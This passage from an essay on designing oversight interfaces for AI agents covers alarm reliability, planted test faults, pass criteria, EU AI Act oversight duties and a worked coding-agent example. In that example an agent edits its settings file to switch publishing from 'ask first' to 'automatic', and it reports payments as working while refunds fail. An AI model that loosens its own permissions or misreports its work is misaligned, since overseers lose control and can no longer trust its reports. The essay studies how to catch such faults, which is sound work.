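Another objection to the requirements is that people ignore alarms. They often do so reasonably, because few of the alarms are real. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 90% of dangerous actions and 2% of harmless ones. For every 1,000 actions, it will raise an average of about 20 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so only about one alarm in 23 is real. Making the alarm louder would not change that ratio, but if the detector flagged only 0.1% of harmless actions, nearly half of the alarms would be real.

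Designers should measure how often each alarm is right as well as how many dangers it catches. They could move less reliable signals to a list that the overseer reads at a convenient time, but a delayed warning may come too late. Making a detector stricter to reduce false alarms will probably cause it to miss more dangers.

### A second reviewer

The seventh requirement applies when a second person reviews the work. The reviewer may adopt the first overseer's assumptions, as the helper in the operating room did. To prevent this, the interface could first show only the original request, the current state and the raw results, then reveal the agent's report and the first overseer's notes after the reviewer has recorded an assessment.

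This takes more effort than asking a colleague for a quick look, because the reviewer has to work some things out again. It makes sense mainly when an action can't be undone or the first overseer has been stuck for a while. The medical simulations support the idea only indirectly, but a direct experiment would be easy to run with coding agents. Researchers could give 100 programmers the same faulty program and a plausible but wrong explanation, and have half of them read the explanation first.

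### Questions and planted faults

An organisation can plant errors to check whether overseers notice them. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries, and suggest that a missed one could prompt a break, a change of task or more training. The overseer could also answer a few freeze-probe questions during a pause. Like the early failures in the Berlin experiments, planted errors might improve checking as well as measure it.

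The planted faults need to vary in difficulty. Otherwise an organisation could get almost any result it wanted by choosing easier or harder ones. Overseers may also learn to recognise planted faults without getting better at finding real ones.

A planted fault must never reach customers. It is safest in a separate copy of the work, which the system deletes after the test. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

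Individual scores would be a poor basis for that anyway. If someone catches 12 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 36% to 81%. Combined results from many people are more useful for finding problems with the interface.

### Pass criteria

The tests below check whether an interface meets each requirement. The thresholds are proposals with no experimental basis, so an organisation with more at stake should choose stricter ones.

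| Requirement | Test | The interface passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent state | Make the agent report success after uploading to the wrong place | The screen shows the true state every time, and at least 90% of overseers notice the mismatch |
| 2. Visible changes | Change a permission while the overseer is busy elsewhere | At least 90% can state the current permission when they return |
| 3. Untested parts | Remove all tests for one function, then plant a fault in it | Overseers catch more faults than with a simple count of passed tests |
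| 4. Contrary evidence | Give a misleading early result, then evidence against it | More overseers correct a wrong assessment, and no more abandon a correct one |
| 5. Return | Let the work depart from the overseer's expectations during a break | At least 90% identify the departure within two minutes |
| 6. Interruptions | Mix dangerous requests into a long session | Overseers stop at least 90% of them, with no decline by the last hour |
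| 7. Second reviewer | Plant a fault and supply a wrong diagnosis | More reviewers find the fault than when they see the diagnosis first |
| 8. Planted faults | Compare planted faults with real errors found later | Teams that catch more planted faults also let fewer real errors through |

The fourth test has to check that people keep correct assessments as well as drop wrong ones, because a display that made them doubt everything would lead them to drop the correct ones too.

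These tests need more people than most studies so far have used. To be fairly sure that at least 90% of overseers would notice something, a researcher needs 29 people in a row to notice it. If the true rate were only 90%, a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). If one person misses it, the test needs 46 people, and the other 45 must all notice it.

Comparing two interfaces requires an even larger study. Suppose overseers catch 40% of planted faults with the old display and 60% with the new one. If each person sees one fault, the study would need about 97 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing each person several faults would reduce that number, but not in proportion, because a careful person is likely to be careful each time.

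### What organisations have to do

Most of the eight requirements concern the screen and the information behind it, but Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that no interface can solve the problem alone. They said developers should build tools that keep people thinking while an agent works, and the organisations that use agents should protect people's attention and skills.

Proposals for developers include asking "what evidence would change your mind?" before an important approval, presenting related changes as one batch, and comparing the agent's summaries with the raw records. Organisations should schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They should also avoid giving oversight to someone who benefits from approving the result, which is difficult when the overseer is the developer who wants the feature finished.

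Oversight may be getting worse if people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. If developers use those approvals to train the next agent, training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Better oversight would therefore also improve the training data.

Many of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and nobody has yet tested the whole combination with AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. A company that adds such measures could lose customers to one that doesn't.

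### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act has a general rule on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
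- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the law considers this disproportionate. Separate confirmation fits the seventh requirement, because two people who discuss a match before looking at it are not really checking it independently.

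These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A coding agent is not high-risk just because it writes code, so many of the agents described here would fall outside Article 14.

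The article lists what people must be able to do but sets no standard for how well they must do it. An interface could have a stop button and a warning about automation bias while its users still miss most errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause this bias, and that the duty to make people aware of it will be hard to enforce. Warnings may also not be enough, since many students in the Berlin experiments followed a wrong diagnosis despite explicit warnings.

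Even the stop button needs careful design. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could leave some customers' records in the old system and some in the new one. To stop safely, the agent might have to finish the current step or undo it.

### When person and agent share an error

The third objection is to the aim of keeping the person and the agent in agreement about the situation. The National Academies distinguish team situation awareness, which is how far each member knows what their own job requires, from shared situation awareness, which is how far members have the same picture of the things they both need to know. But two members can have the same picture and both be wrong. If an agent and its overseer both wrongly believe that refunds work, questioning them about it would show perfect agreement.

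Lou and colleagues argue that agents make this worse. An agent's early answer can influence the person's response, which the agent then treats as new evidence. Each round may look sensible while the person and the agent move further from what the person originally wanted. This conflicts with the usual theory, which assumes that team members correct each other as they exchange information. Lou and colleagues also describe "oversight decoupling", in which the person correctly understands the state of the task but can't see how the agent's way of making decisions has changed.

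One theoretical commentary recommends that people approve the work again at fixed points, such as before an agent goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or hands part of the job to another system. The commentary does not show how often these problems occur, but the Royal Majesty's chart and map already demonstrated the basic danger, which is why the first requirement is an independent source.

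A second AI system may not be independent enough. Hildebrandt notes that agents built on the same base model are likely to make related errors, and suggests using different models where safety is critical. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are unrelated, both miss only 4% of faults. But if neither can detect a particular 10% of faults, and they miss others independently, both will miss about 11%, and their agreement that there is no fault will be much weaker evidence than it seems.

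### One screen for a coding agent

The invented online shop from the freeze-probe example shows how the eight requirements might work together. An agent is moving the shop to a new payment provider. The overseer leaves at 13:20 and returns at 14:10 to this screen.

| Part of the screen | What the overseer sees | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Live shop: old provider. Test copy: new provider. Both read directly from the servers at 14:09 | 1 |
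| Changes | 13:31: publishing changed from "ask first" to "automatic" by an edit to the settings file. Not yet acknowledged | 2 |
| Tests | 212 passed, 12 skipped. No test covers refunds | 3 |
| Evidence against "Payments work" | A trial refund failed at 13:48. Refunds last confirmed independently before the change of provider | 4 |
| Your expectations | Expected: newest payment software. Found: an older version | 5 |
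| Waiting for you | Publishing to the live shop is on hold. Three minor questions can wait | 6 |
| Second review | Send the evidence to a colleague, without the agent's report or your notes | 7 |
| Practice | Two questions about the current state before you continue | 8 |

If the aim is to measure what the overseer already knows, the two questions should appear before everything else. The permission change, the failed refund and the hold on publishing should come next. The overseer can open the other parts when needed.

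Publishing is on hold because it depends on a permission change that nobody has acknowledged. Without the hold, the agent would have published to the live shop at 13:52 without asking, as its new settings allow. The hold has delayed publishing by 18 minutes, which is minor if the shop would have taken real customers' money while refunds were broken.

The overseer restores "ask first" and asks about the failed refund. The agent replies that the trial used an expired test card, which is plausible. The overseer repeats the trial with a valid card to check whether that fully explains the failure. The provider accepts the refund, and the overseer could easily stop there.

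Because the next step affects real customers, the overseer sends the evidence to a colleague. The colleague sees a purchase of £20.00 and a refund of £0.20, and asks why they differ. The new provider counts money in pence, but the agent's refund code sends pounds. The overseer had seen the same figures but was checking only whether the provider had accepted the refund.

This screen could still miss a fault in the shop's gift cards. If nobody had listed gift cards among the things the shop must handle, the screen would not show them as untested, and the colleague would have no result to question. The organisation might discover the gap by planting a gift-card fault in a copy of the shop. If no overseer caught it, the organisation would then add gift cards to the list.
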